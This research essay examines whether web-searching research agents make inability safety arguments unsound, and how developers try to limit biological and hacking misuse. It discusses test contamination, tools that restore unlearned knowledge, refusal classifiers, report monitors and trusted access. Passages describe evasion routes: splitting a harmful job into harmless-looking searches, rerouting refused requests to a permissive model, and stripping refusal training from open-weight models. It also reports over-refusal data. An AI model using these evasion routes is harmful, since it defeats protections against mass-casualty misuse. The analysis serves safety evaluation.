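The formula for the DNA task also suggests that skilled people from neighbouring fields, who lack only the right papers, have the most to gain. Suppose a report raises the chance of having a workable plan, *w*, from 0.48 to 0.93. For a novice who succeeds at the hands-on work 41% of the time, overall success rises from 20% to 38%. For a skilled person who succeeds at it 90% of the time, overall success rises from 43% to 84%. The skilled person gains more than twice as many percentage points and is also better able to catch an error in the report.

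These numbers are illustrative, and direct evidence is scarce. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists with doctorates improved more than students did, but the difference could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that expertise may explain why demonstrations pairing AI systems with trained researchers had better results than their own study. The seven specialists who tested ChatGPT agent also expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to benefit most.

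Moulange argues that safety research has focused too much on novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit, and that people with moderate skill and resources pose the greater danger. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight because its results could be dangerous.

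## What does web search do to a claim that a model is incapable?

A research agent can look things up, so a test of its model's stored knowledge may badly underestimate what users can do with the agent. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models that had lost certain facts, or had never learned them, could often use those facts once a tool or a tester supplied the text. A system that fails at a dangerous task may also still give a person the compiled knowledge to do it. But search does not help with every kind of task. In OpenAI's hacking tests, most of the apparent benefit of search came from solutions that other people had posted online.

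### The argument, premise by premise

Engineers in other industries present such claims in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the practice began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

*Safety Cases* (2024) describes the usual form of an inability argument for AI. A red team thinks like a malicious user to work out how someone could cause unacceptable harm with the system. It then designs proxy tasks that are easier to test than the harm itself, but that any system capable of the harm should be able to do. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after extra training on them, and that it will keep failing for as long as it is in use.

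The conclusion that a model is incapable is very strong. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument of this kind but does not claim that it would be sound, even for near-future systems.

For a research agent, the argument needs four premises:

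1. The tested model fails the harmful task, or a good proxy for it.
2. The test used the strongest setup that users will have.
3. The knowledge that the model lacks cannot reach it from outside.
4. The user cannot supply whatever else is missing.

Giving a model web search can make the first premise false. The premise also depends on a fair choice of tasks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through an inability argument about hacking and warned that commercial pressure could lead testers to pick tasks that the system does badly.

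The second premise fails if the developer switches search off for the test, or leaves it on but uses it poorly. Goemans and colleagues' most demanding testing standard includes a web browser, agent software and extra training. The software alone can change the results a great deal. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to figures from the test's organisers that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. When OpenAI tested the helpful-only version of deep research on hacking, it adjusted the settings and tools to improve the results without browsing, but not those with browsing.

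Search makes the third premise false. Even if the premise held when the model was tested, it could become false later because the web changes. If someone publishes a missing measurement next month, the agent can read it, even though nobody has altered the model.

### Why a score of zero can mislead

The fourth premise fails when the user and the agent have different weaknesses. Suppose a job has two parts, choosing the right alloy and welding method, and then doing the welding. An agent makes the right choice 90% of the time but cannot weld, so its score for the whole job is

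0.9 × 0 = 0.

An apprentice welds well enough 60% of the time but, working alone, chooses correctly only 10% of the time. The apprentice's chance of success is therefore 6%. With the agent's choice to follow, it could rise to

0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

The agent would fail every time if tested alone, yet it could make the apprentice nine times as likely to succeed, so its score of zero doesn't measure how much it would help. The 54% is optimistic because people often reject or misapply good advice, as the novices in the desk trial did.

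In their template, Goemans and colleagues describe uplift experiments with people as well as automated tests of the system alone, which show what a skilled person might achieve by building an agent with it. They judge a system by whether it lets someone perform at the level of a more skilled attacker, for example by raising a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. A system could provide that much help without completing an attack itself. They acknowledge that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data on people.

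### When the test's answers are online

Search can also make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's hacking tests for deep research used more than 100 public "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to find a secret piece of text, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable computer system. People who solve these challenges often publish their solutions, and in many runs the agent found a crucial step, or the flag itself, in a published solution.

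Browsing contamination occurs when a model scores higher on a test because it found the answers or hints online. Developers have long tried to keep test answers out of training data, but an agent can still find them during the test.

OpenAI removed the contaminated runs and recalculated the agent's success rate for a single attempt.

| Level of challenge | All runs with browsing | Contaminated runs removed |
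|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

After this correction, the scores with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other. OpenAI concluded that browsing may not have meaningfully improved the agent's hacking, and that contamination explained most of the apparent gain.

The college scores also give a rough idea of how common contamination was. For the success rate to fall from 56.8% to 39%, about 29 of every 100 runs must have been contaminated if all of those runs succeeded, and more if some failed. It is not always clear whether a run was contaminated. An agent may come across part of a solution without looking for it, or read a solution to a different challenge, which OpenAI does not count as contamination.

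A later test supports the conclusion that search adds little to hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) also tested hacking in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, for which they retrained OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. They blocked websites with solutions to the hacking challenges and saw no cheating. The model did not try to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses that browsing would not have fixed, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

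In biology, by contrast, Wallace and colleagues name browsing and the removal of refusals as the two main sources of improvement. This makes sense if the biology questions depended more on knowledge and the hacking challenges more on trying things out on a particular machine. A finding that search adds nothing in one field is therefore weak evidence that it adds nothing in another.

### When looking up the answer is the danger

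Suppose a test asks an agent to diagnose a fault in a boat's engine, and the agent finds the answer in the manufacturer's repair manual. The result is poor evidence that the agent can reason about engines, but a boat owner could get the same answer the same way and fix the engine. If the agent had found the examiner's answer key instead, the result would not carry over to real repairs, because they have no answer key to find.

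A looked-up answer therefore spoils a test of reasoning, but it is part of the danger if a user could obtain it the same way for a real task. Let *u* be the share of real tasks for which a usable answer is online, *a* the agent's success rate on those tasks, and *b* its success rate on the rest. Its overall success rate is

*p* = *u* × *a* + (1 − *u*) × *b*.

In the college hacking challenges, *b* was 0.39. With *a* at 1 and *u* at 0.29, as in the rough estimate above, *p* is 0.57, which matches the score before the correction. An attacker facing a new system has no published solution to look up, so *u* is close to 0 and the corrected 39% is the better estimate. For someone trying to reproduce published work, *u* could be much higher. If *u* were 0.8, the same agent would succeed 88% of the time.

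That last figure is only an illustration, since hacking scores are weak evidence of performance in other subjects. When the literature is scattered, the agent also has to assemble the answer from several papers, so *a* would be well below 1. But *u* is high for this kind of misuse because the knowledge is already public.

Correcting for contamination can hide some of the danger. When Wallace and colleagues tested whether models could find errors in laboratory protocols, they blocked a public website where scientists share protocols, because the models could have found the answers there. This was sensible for measuring reasoning, but a real user's agent could read that website. A developer who publishes only the corrected score leaves out help that users will have.

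OpenAI avoided this mistake in its overall rating for hacking by also considering the scores with contaminated runs included. With those runs counted, the agent solved 70% of the professional challenges when it had 12 attempts at each. This was still below the High threshold, so the rating did not depend on which runs OpenAI excluded.

The cleanest way to keep an agent from finding a test's answers online is to use unpublished questions on subjects covered in published work, as OpenAI did with its 350 virology questions. The agent could not look up the questions or their answers, but browsing still improved its score because it found useful information. A user could expect similar help.

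### Can a model stay ignorant if it can search?

Some developers try to make a model truly incapable by leaving hazardous texts out of its training data. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, and an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To exclude dual-use biology, their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models had much less knowledge of that subject but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated ones. They still lacked most of that knowledge after retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed, over ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood.

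The researchers then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered each question twice, once without the relevant abstract and once with it. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it when someone supplied it.

This experiment is a limited test of research agents because the models did not have to find the abstracts, and the researchers chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading an abstract. A model with little background in a field might do far worse if it had to reconcile ten papers that disagree. The researchers did not test this, so filtering may still make an agent worse at compiling difficult literature.

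O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It stopped models from using the abstracts. But none of the safeguards held when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the text, so the safeguards do not support a claim that an open-weight model stays harmless no matter how someone modifies it.

Milder filtering may achieve little even without search. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

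The other approach is unlearning, which means training a finished model to forget something. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argued that even perfect forgetting would not be enough, because anyone can put the knowledge back by including it in the text the model reads. Chen, Liu and colleagues measured this in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026). They made small models forget facts about harmless subjects (100 famous people and the Harry Potter books), then let the models use tools such as web search. A higher score in the table means the model gave more of the correct answer.

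| Subject and model | Original, no tools | After forgetting, no tools | Original, with tools | After forgetting, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |

On famous people, the model with tools scored higher after forgetting than the original had from memory. But tools also helped the original model, so it is fairer to compare the two models with tools. Forgetting lowered the score for famous people by 13.1 points without tools and by only 6 with them. By this measure, tools cancelled about half of the forgetting in Qwen-3-4B on both subjects and about three quarters of it in Qwen-2.5-7B.

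Chen and colleagues then trained the models in simulated searches not to look for the forgotten facts or reveal them. For Qwen-3-4B with tools, this cut the score from 68.6 to 47.5 for famous people and from 29.8 to 15.8 for Harry Potter, still somewhat above the scores without tools. Because the training gave its highest reward for refusing or giving an uninformative answer, it taught the models to hold back. That is a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the models are incapable.

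*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for two eight-billion-parameter models tested on facts about fictional authors. Access to an offline search tool lowered the average score on forgotten facts from 29.7 to 12.9, but it also lowered the score on facts the models were supposed to keep, from 34.9 to 17.3. One model often returned no answer when it had the tool. The models were evidently using search badly, so their low scores are not a sign of successful forgetting.

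It is also unclear whether search could have helped the models Lin and colleagues tested. They describe a collection of documents about all 200 authors, but write in a caption that the search tool never had access to the forgotten facts. Chen and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence of what search can restore. Lin and colleagues' results are still a useful warning, because testing one model alone did not predict how the whole agent would behave. The version of that model that seemed to have forgotten the most when tested alone scored highest on the forgotten facts once it had both search and a stored memory.

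Facts about celebrities and famous novels are unusually easy to find. Search would probably restore less knowledge from a scattered technical literature, because agents still miss most of the papers that specialists cite. But that protection exists only because current search tools are weak, and it will shrink as they improve, even if the model stays the same.

### Could the user have found it alone?

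In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues raise the objection that if a model needs a search tool to answer a dangerous question, it probably adds little, because a person could use the same tool without the model.

The objection that people could find the same information online themselves is convincing when the answer is on one easily found page, as with a fact about a Harry Potter character, or when the user is an expert who knows where to look. It is much weaker when the answer is spread over papers from different fields, which a person has to find and understand before combining them. In the trials, AI gave novices a large advantage over the internet alone on written questions but no clear advantage in the laboratory, so the objection holds up better for practical work.

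The objection also changes the claim from "the system cannot help anyone do this" to "the system helps no more than a search engine", which needs different evidence. Let *s* be a person's chance of success with search alone and *g* their chance with the agent. The first claim requires *g* to be very low, while the second requires only that the uplift, *g* − *s*, be small. If *s* is 40% and *g* is 41%, the agent makes almost no difference, but a person using it is far from incapable. If *s* is 0.1% and *g* is 1%, success is still rare but ten times as likely with the agent.

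A developer who replaces the first claim with the second therefore has to measure how well people do with search alone. Goemans and colleagues recommend this for setting thresholds, and they prefer experiments to experts' guesses.

### What a sound inability claim must test

The claim has to cover the whole system people will use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes a standard definition in which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". For a research agent, the system includes the model, the harness, the search tool and any subscription databases or files users can connect. The developer of an open-weight model cannot know which tools people will add, so it should test with the best ones available. The developer also needs a wider margin of safety because, as Goemans and colleagues point out, nobody can recall copies of the model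 after release.

The test should use a helpful-only version of the model and unpublished questions whose answers are scattered across published work. The developer should put as much effort into getting good results with search as without it, and publish both scores. If some answers have leaked online, it should also report results with and without the contaminated runs. For a model with filtered training data, or one trained to forget, the score with search on is the important one.

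In an uplift trial, novices and skilled workers from neighbouring fields then have to try to use what the agent compiles. Without this trial, the fourth premise has no support, however badly the agent performs alone.

Even a thorough test can underestimate a model's ability. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound because different prompts, longer runs or a better harness could bring out more. A model that scores just below a danger threshold may therefore already be above it. The developer needs the score to be well below the threshold, and has to repeat the test when the model, the harness, the search tool or the relevant literature changes substantially. Goemans and colleagues would add a written procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline.

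The experiments with people are the hardest part to keep current, because new models can come out while a trial is still running. A developer that waits for its results could end up with good evidence about a system that most of its users have already replaced.

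## What can limit misuse of an agent that reads the open web?

If a developer can no longer argue that its research agent is unable to help with misuse, it has to rely on safeguards. These can restore much of the earlier difficulty of compiling scattered literature for people who depend on a company's agent and whose requests make a harmful purpose clear. They do far less to hinder skilled researchers whose work also has legitimate uses, and almost nothing to hinder someone who runs an open-weight agent on their own hardware.

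A company can act on the user's request, on the sources the agent reads, on its notes and report, or on the user's account.

### Why a research task is harder to judge than a question

A filter on a chatbot has to judge one question and one answer. A research agent may run 80 searches for a single report, and each can look harmless even if the sum does not. Someone who looks up where a person works, which running club they belong to and which school their children attend has made three ordinary searches, but the combined answers show when the house is empty. Suppose a filter gives each search *x* a danger score *h*(*x*) and blocks anything above a limit *T*. It will let every step through if

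*h*(*x*₁) < *T*, *h*(*x*₂) < *T*, …, *h*(*x*ₙ) < *T*,

even when the score for the whole set would be far above *T*. Officials who declassified military facts one at a time had the same problem.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case outside biology in which a buyer in Russia used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic found this kind of misuse especially hard to identify because each request for a price, a tender document or a supplier seemed ordinary.

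People also find it hard to judge a finished answer. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, had three doctoral candidates rate answers to 173 high-risk scientific questions, which took them about an hour and a half per answer. When they gave each answer a single score for harm, their agreement was only 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed much better, at 0.81 and 0.77, when they separately rated how usable the answer was and how much new risk it added. Li and colleagues therefore score harm as

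*S* = *H* × *R* × (*E* + *N*)/8.

*H* is the severity of the hazard, from 1 to 5. *R* is 0 if the system refuses and 1 if it answers. *E* is how usable the answer is and *N* is how much new risk it adds, each from 1 to 4. An answer can get a high *N* even if every fact in it is public, as long as the facts were hard to combine, so this score counts compiling itself as a harm. In tests, research agents answered some harmful requests that their underlying models refused, and the agents' average harm score was 32.3% higher than that of ordinary models.

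In one respect, though, a hosted agent makes misuse easier to notice. Its user usually states the aim in one request, and the company's computers then hold the plan, the notes and the report, whereas someone using a search engine leaves scattered queries that nobody connects. The US Army could refuse piecemeal requests for its units' ratings because people had to ask the Army for them. A company that hosts an agent is in a similar position, as long as it looks at the whole job.

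### Refusing the request

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that block requests or answers they identify as hazardous. SecureBio tested both layers together on GPT-5.6 Sol with BioTIER, a set of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best models.

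OpenAI called the safeguards for the GPT-5.6 family its "most robust yet". That can be true despite the 66% figure, because OpenAI was comparing them with its own earlier safeguards and may define "high-risk" differently from SecureBio. Still, a third of the prompts that specialists thought a model should refuse got an answer.

Even a 1% error rate on safe prompts produces many mistaken refusals, because most prompts are safe. If 100 of every million biology prompts were high-risk, safeguards with Sol's error rates would stop 66 of those 100 but also refuse about 10,000 harmless prompts, or roughly 150 for each dangerous one stopped. The share of high-risk prompts is hypothetical, but any realistic figure would be small, so a company can't treat a single refusal as good evidence against a user.

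SecureBio found a different weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. One test measures whether an agent will help get hazardous orders past DNA suppliers' screening. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request because of their training, but an early version of Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Every version with the full production safeguards also refused them all, so an ordinary customer would not have noticed the fault. It still mattered because attackers sometimes defeat classifiers, and a company may switch them off for trusted customers, which leaves the model's training as the main protection.

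Refusals also obstruct legitimate research. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* pairs 61 routine analyses, adapted from published studies, with 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio concluded that refusals depended more on a task's wording than on its biology. LatchBio's experts had made the hazards hard to spot, so these results don't mean that agents would accept an openly dangerous request.

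LatchBio's and SecureBio's tests cover different work, so LatchBio's results don't necessarily contradict the 99% that SecureBio reported. SecureBio's figure is for safe prompts, which BioTIER separates from dual-use ones, while many of LatchBio's routine tasks involve pathogens. Models will rarely refuse a student asking about photosynthesis but may refuse a virologist several times a day. In May 2026, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, which helped to build LatchBio's test, described using leading models for bioengineering as a daily experience of "frustration".

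Having models reason more about each task might help, since most refusals came from filters that acted before the model could consider the request. GPT-5.5's filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. When LatchBio asked models to judge whether a task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%, but in one setup GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose to 20%.

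### Limiting what the agent can read

A company could instead answer most requests but keep hazardous papers away from the agent by blocking certain websites or removing documents from the collections it searches. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, tried three filters on a large collection of coronavirus papers. The narrowest removed 0.46% of the collection and the broadest 70.40%.

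The broad filter would make an agent nearly useless to a hospital planner during an outbreak. The narrow filter would work well if the danger lay in a few papers that each gave a complete method, so that little compiling was needed. But if the knowledge is dangerous only when combined across papers, the filter would leave almost all of it available.

Blocking sites has an advantage over removing hazardous texts from a model's training data, which achieves little if the agent can read the same texts online. A company can also update its list of blocked sites in a day, without training a new model.

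### Checking the plan, the notes and the report

The pieces first appear together in the agent's notes and report, so a check at that point can catch a combination that no single search revealed. For example, a monitor that read only the boatbuilder's notes would process a twentieth as much text as one that read every page. In a system with sub-agents, the monitor would have to read the lead agent's notes, because each sub-agent sees only part of the job.

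Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) built a research system with checks at four stages and tested it on 828 requests (*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*). The ranges in the table cover five models.

| What the check examines | Problems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 33% to 45% | 8% to 10% |
| The research plan | 10% to 15% | 16% to 58% |
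| The sources | 65% to 88% | Not reported |
| The final report | 41% to 61% | 0% to 6% |

With all four checks, the system's rate of successful defence rose by an average of 16.5 percentage points, to between 54% and 61%. It wrongly refused 6% to 7% of harmless requests. Huang and colleagues added the checks gradually for only one model, o4-mini, and there the request check alone produced about 60% of the improvement.

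That result probably understates the value of checking the report for scientific misuse. Many of the test's harmful requests came from general safety tests on subjects such as hate and privacy, where the problem is often obvious from the start. Some others were just badly formatted or far too long. When an agent compiles hazardous information, the problem is more likely to show up late, but the checks on finished reports missed at least four in ten problems.

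Parts of the system are also suited to protecting an honest user from bad material on the web, and are the wrong design for stopping a user who intends harm. The source check looks for malicious pages and rates the rest for helpfulness, authority and timeliness, so a dual-use paper in a respected journal would score highly. When a check is inconclusive, the system leaves the decision to the user, who may be the one intending harm.

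### Deciding who may use the agent

A company that keeps records can review an account's activity over weeks, spot a pattern that isn't visible in any single report, and ban the user. It can also decide in advance who may use its most capable tools, which is called verified or trusted access.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company vets organisations that want to use a model built for the life sciences. OpenAI reviews whether an organisation has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight and the ability to control access. It also checks the identity of businesses and other non-government applicants. Approved organisations must limit the model to authorised staff who need it.

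In return, these users get fewer refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions, and its intended uses include finding literature. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI looks for signs of misuse and can restrict or withdraw access, but it does not use automated monitors to block the model's answers in real time.

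Verified access deals with the problem that LatchBio measured, because a virologist at an approved institute no longer has to phrase every question to satisfy a filter. It also restores an obstacle for outsiders, who would have to get hired by an approved organisation or deceive OpenAI's reviewers. But a dishonest employee at an approved organisation could finish a report before anyone noticed. The card gives no figures for rejected applicants or withdrawn access, so the public can't tell how strict the checks are.

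The system also favours scientists at established institutions over independent researchers. OpenAI has widened access since June, offering GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*) and sponsored access to eligible university laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, October 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published two weeks after the university offer, again lists trust-based access among the safeguards.

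### Five biology cases at Anthropic

Evidence about real users is rare. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

| Work | What the safeguards did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, for work at a military institute | Blocked the requests about the application | Later, editing of related research documents |
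| A study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with data, study design and ideas |
| A grant application on how the virus family that includes smallpox disables immune defences | Did not block it | A complete draft in about an hour |
| A collection of venom toxins and software to design new ones, with medical aims | Largely did not block it | Help in building both |
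| The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Largely did not block it | Help with the research and its progress reports |

Anthropic concluded that its classifiers held in the first two cases, in the areas they were built to protect. It had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so the last two cases were outside their purpose. In the third case, the application focused on weakening a virus, which researchers also do to develop vaccines.

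The cases provide little evidence of what the scientists intended. Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm or present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Scientists may not even know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The cases are also not typical. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

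The five cases are also only indirect evidence about research agents. Anthropic does not say that any of them involved web search, and it estimated how much Claude helped by its own judgment, without a comparison group. The third case is the closest to compiling literature, because a grant application has to build on existing research, and this one included the hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. All five involved working scientists, so they provide no evidence about novices, but they do support the view that people with training and equipment are the most likely to benefit.

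The first case gives the most reason to doubt that bans work. The scientists had reached Claude through an intermediary platform in a region that Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The platform also began sending the requests Claude would refuse to a more permissive model from another company.

Anthropic decided that trusted access is "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". The cases only partly support this. Knowing the customer would have helped with anonymous accounts, but these scientists worked at real institutions, some with state support. A reviewer would have had to judge the institution's purposes, which is harder than confirming that it exists. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it would sell the access.

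### Agents that no company controls

A safeguard restores only the difference between the agent it blocks and the user's next best option. If *c*₀ is the cost of compiling a literature by hand, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the costs with each agent that will still do the job, the user pays

*c* = min(*c*₀, *c*₁, *c*₂, …).

Suppose the work takes 150 hours by hand, one hour with the best agent and three hours with another. If the best agent refuses, the user can switch to the other and lose two hours, instead of the 149 they would lose by doing the work by hand. A company acting alone can therefore do little to stop a determined user, although it may stop a casual one who gives up after the first refusal.

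Open-weight agents keep that minimum low even if every company refuses, because users can remove the refusal training and run the agents unmonitored. The best open models are nearly as good as the leading model at finding obscure facts. Setting up an agent takes some technical skill, which is a barrier for some novices but not for a state laboratory. One Chinese defence researcher in Anthropic's report was already running a private model alongside Claude to develop military targeting software.

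Abilities can also spread from models with safeguards to models without them. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba and Moonshot, which release open-weight models, of covertly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. In Anthropic's own experiments, a model trained this way could help with dangerous biological work even when few of the collected answers concerned biology, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in making the accusation.

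Search services and publishers still have some control, since an open agent needs pages to read. A search service could look for suspicious patterns in queries, but it can't see the user's aim or the finished report.

### Barriers outside AI

A check on materials works whichever agent a person used, and even if they used none. The best-known example is DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA to order compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and can check who the customer is.

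In the earlier example of a beginner whose chance of success is *k* × *m* × *s* (knowledge, materials and skill), an agent raised that chance from 1 to 4 in 1,000. If stricter control of materials then cut *m* from 0.1 to 0.025, the chance would fall to

0.8 × 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.001,

which is where it started. Safeguards on agents would not have to work at all for this to hold.

Material barriers have been weakening too. Anthropic says cheaper DNA synthesis, standard laboratory kits and easy access to basic equipment may have removed obstacles that once protected the public by accident. AI can also be used against screening. A helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on SecureBio's screening test, so suppliers will have to improve their software as models improve.

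DNA screening is most useful against people who have to order what they need. It would not stop the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's second case, whose group probably had the virus already. Only the institutions and governments responsible for such laboratories can control what happens inside them.
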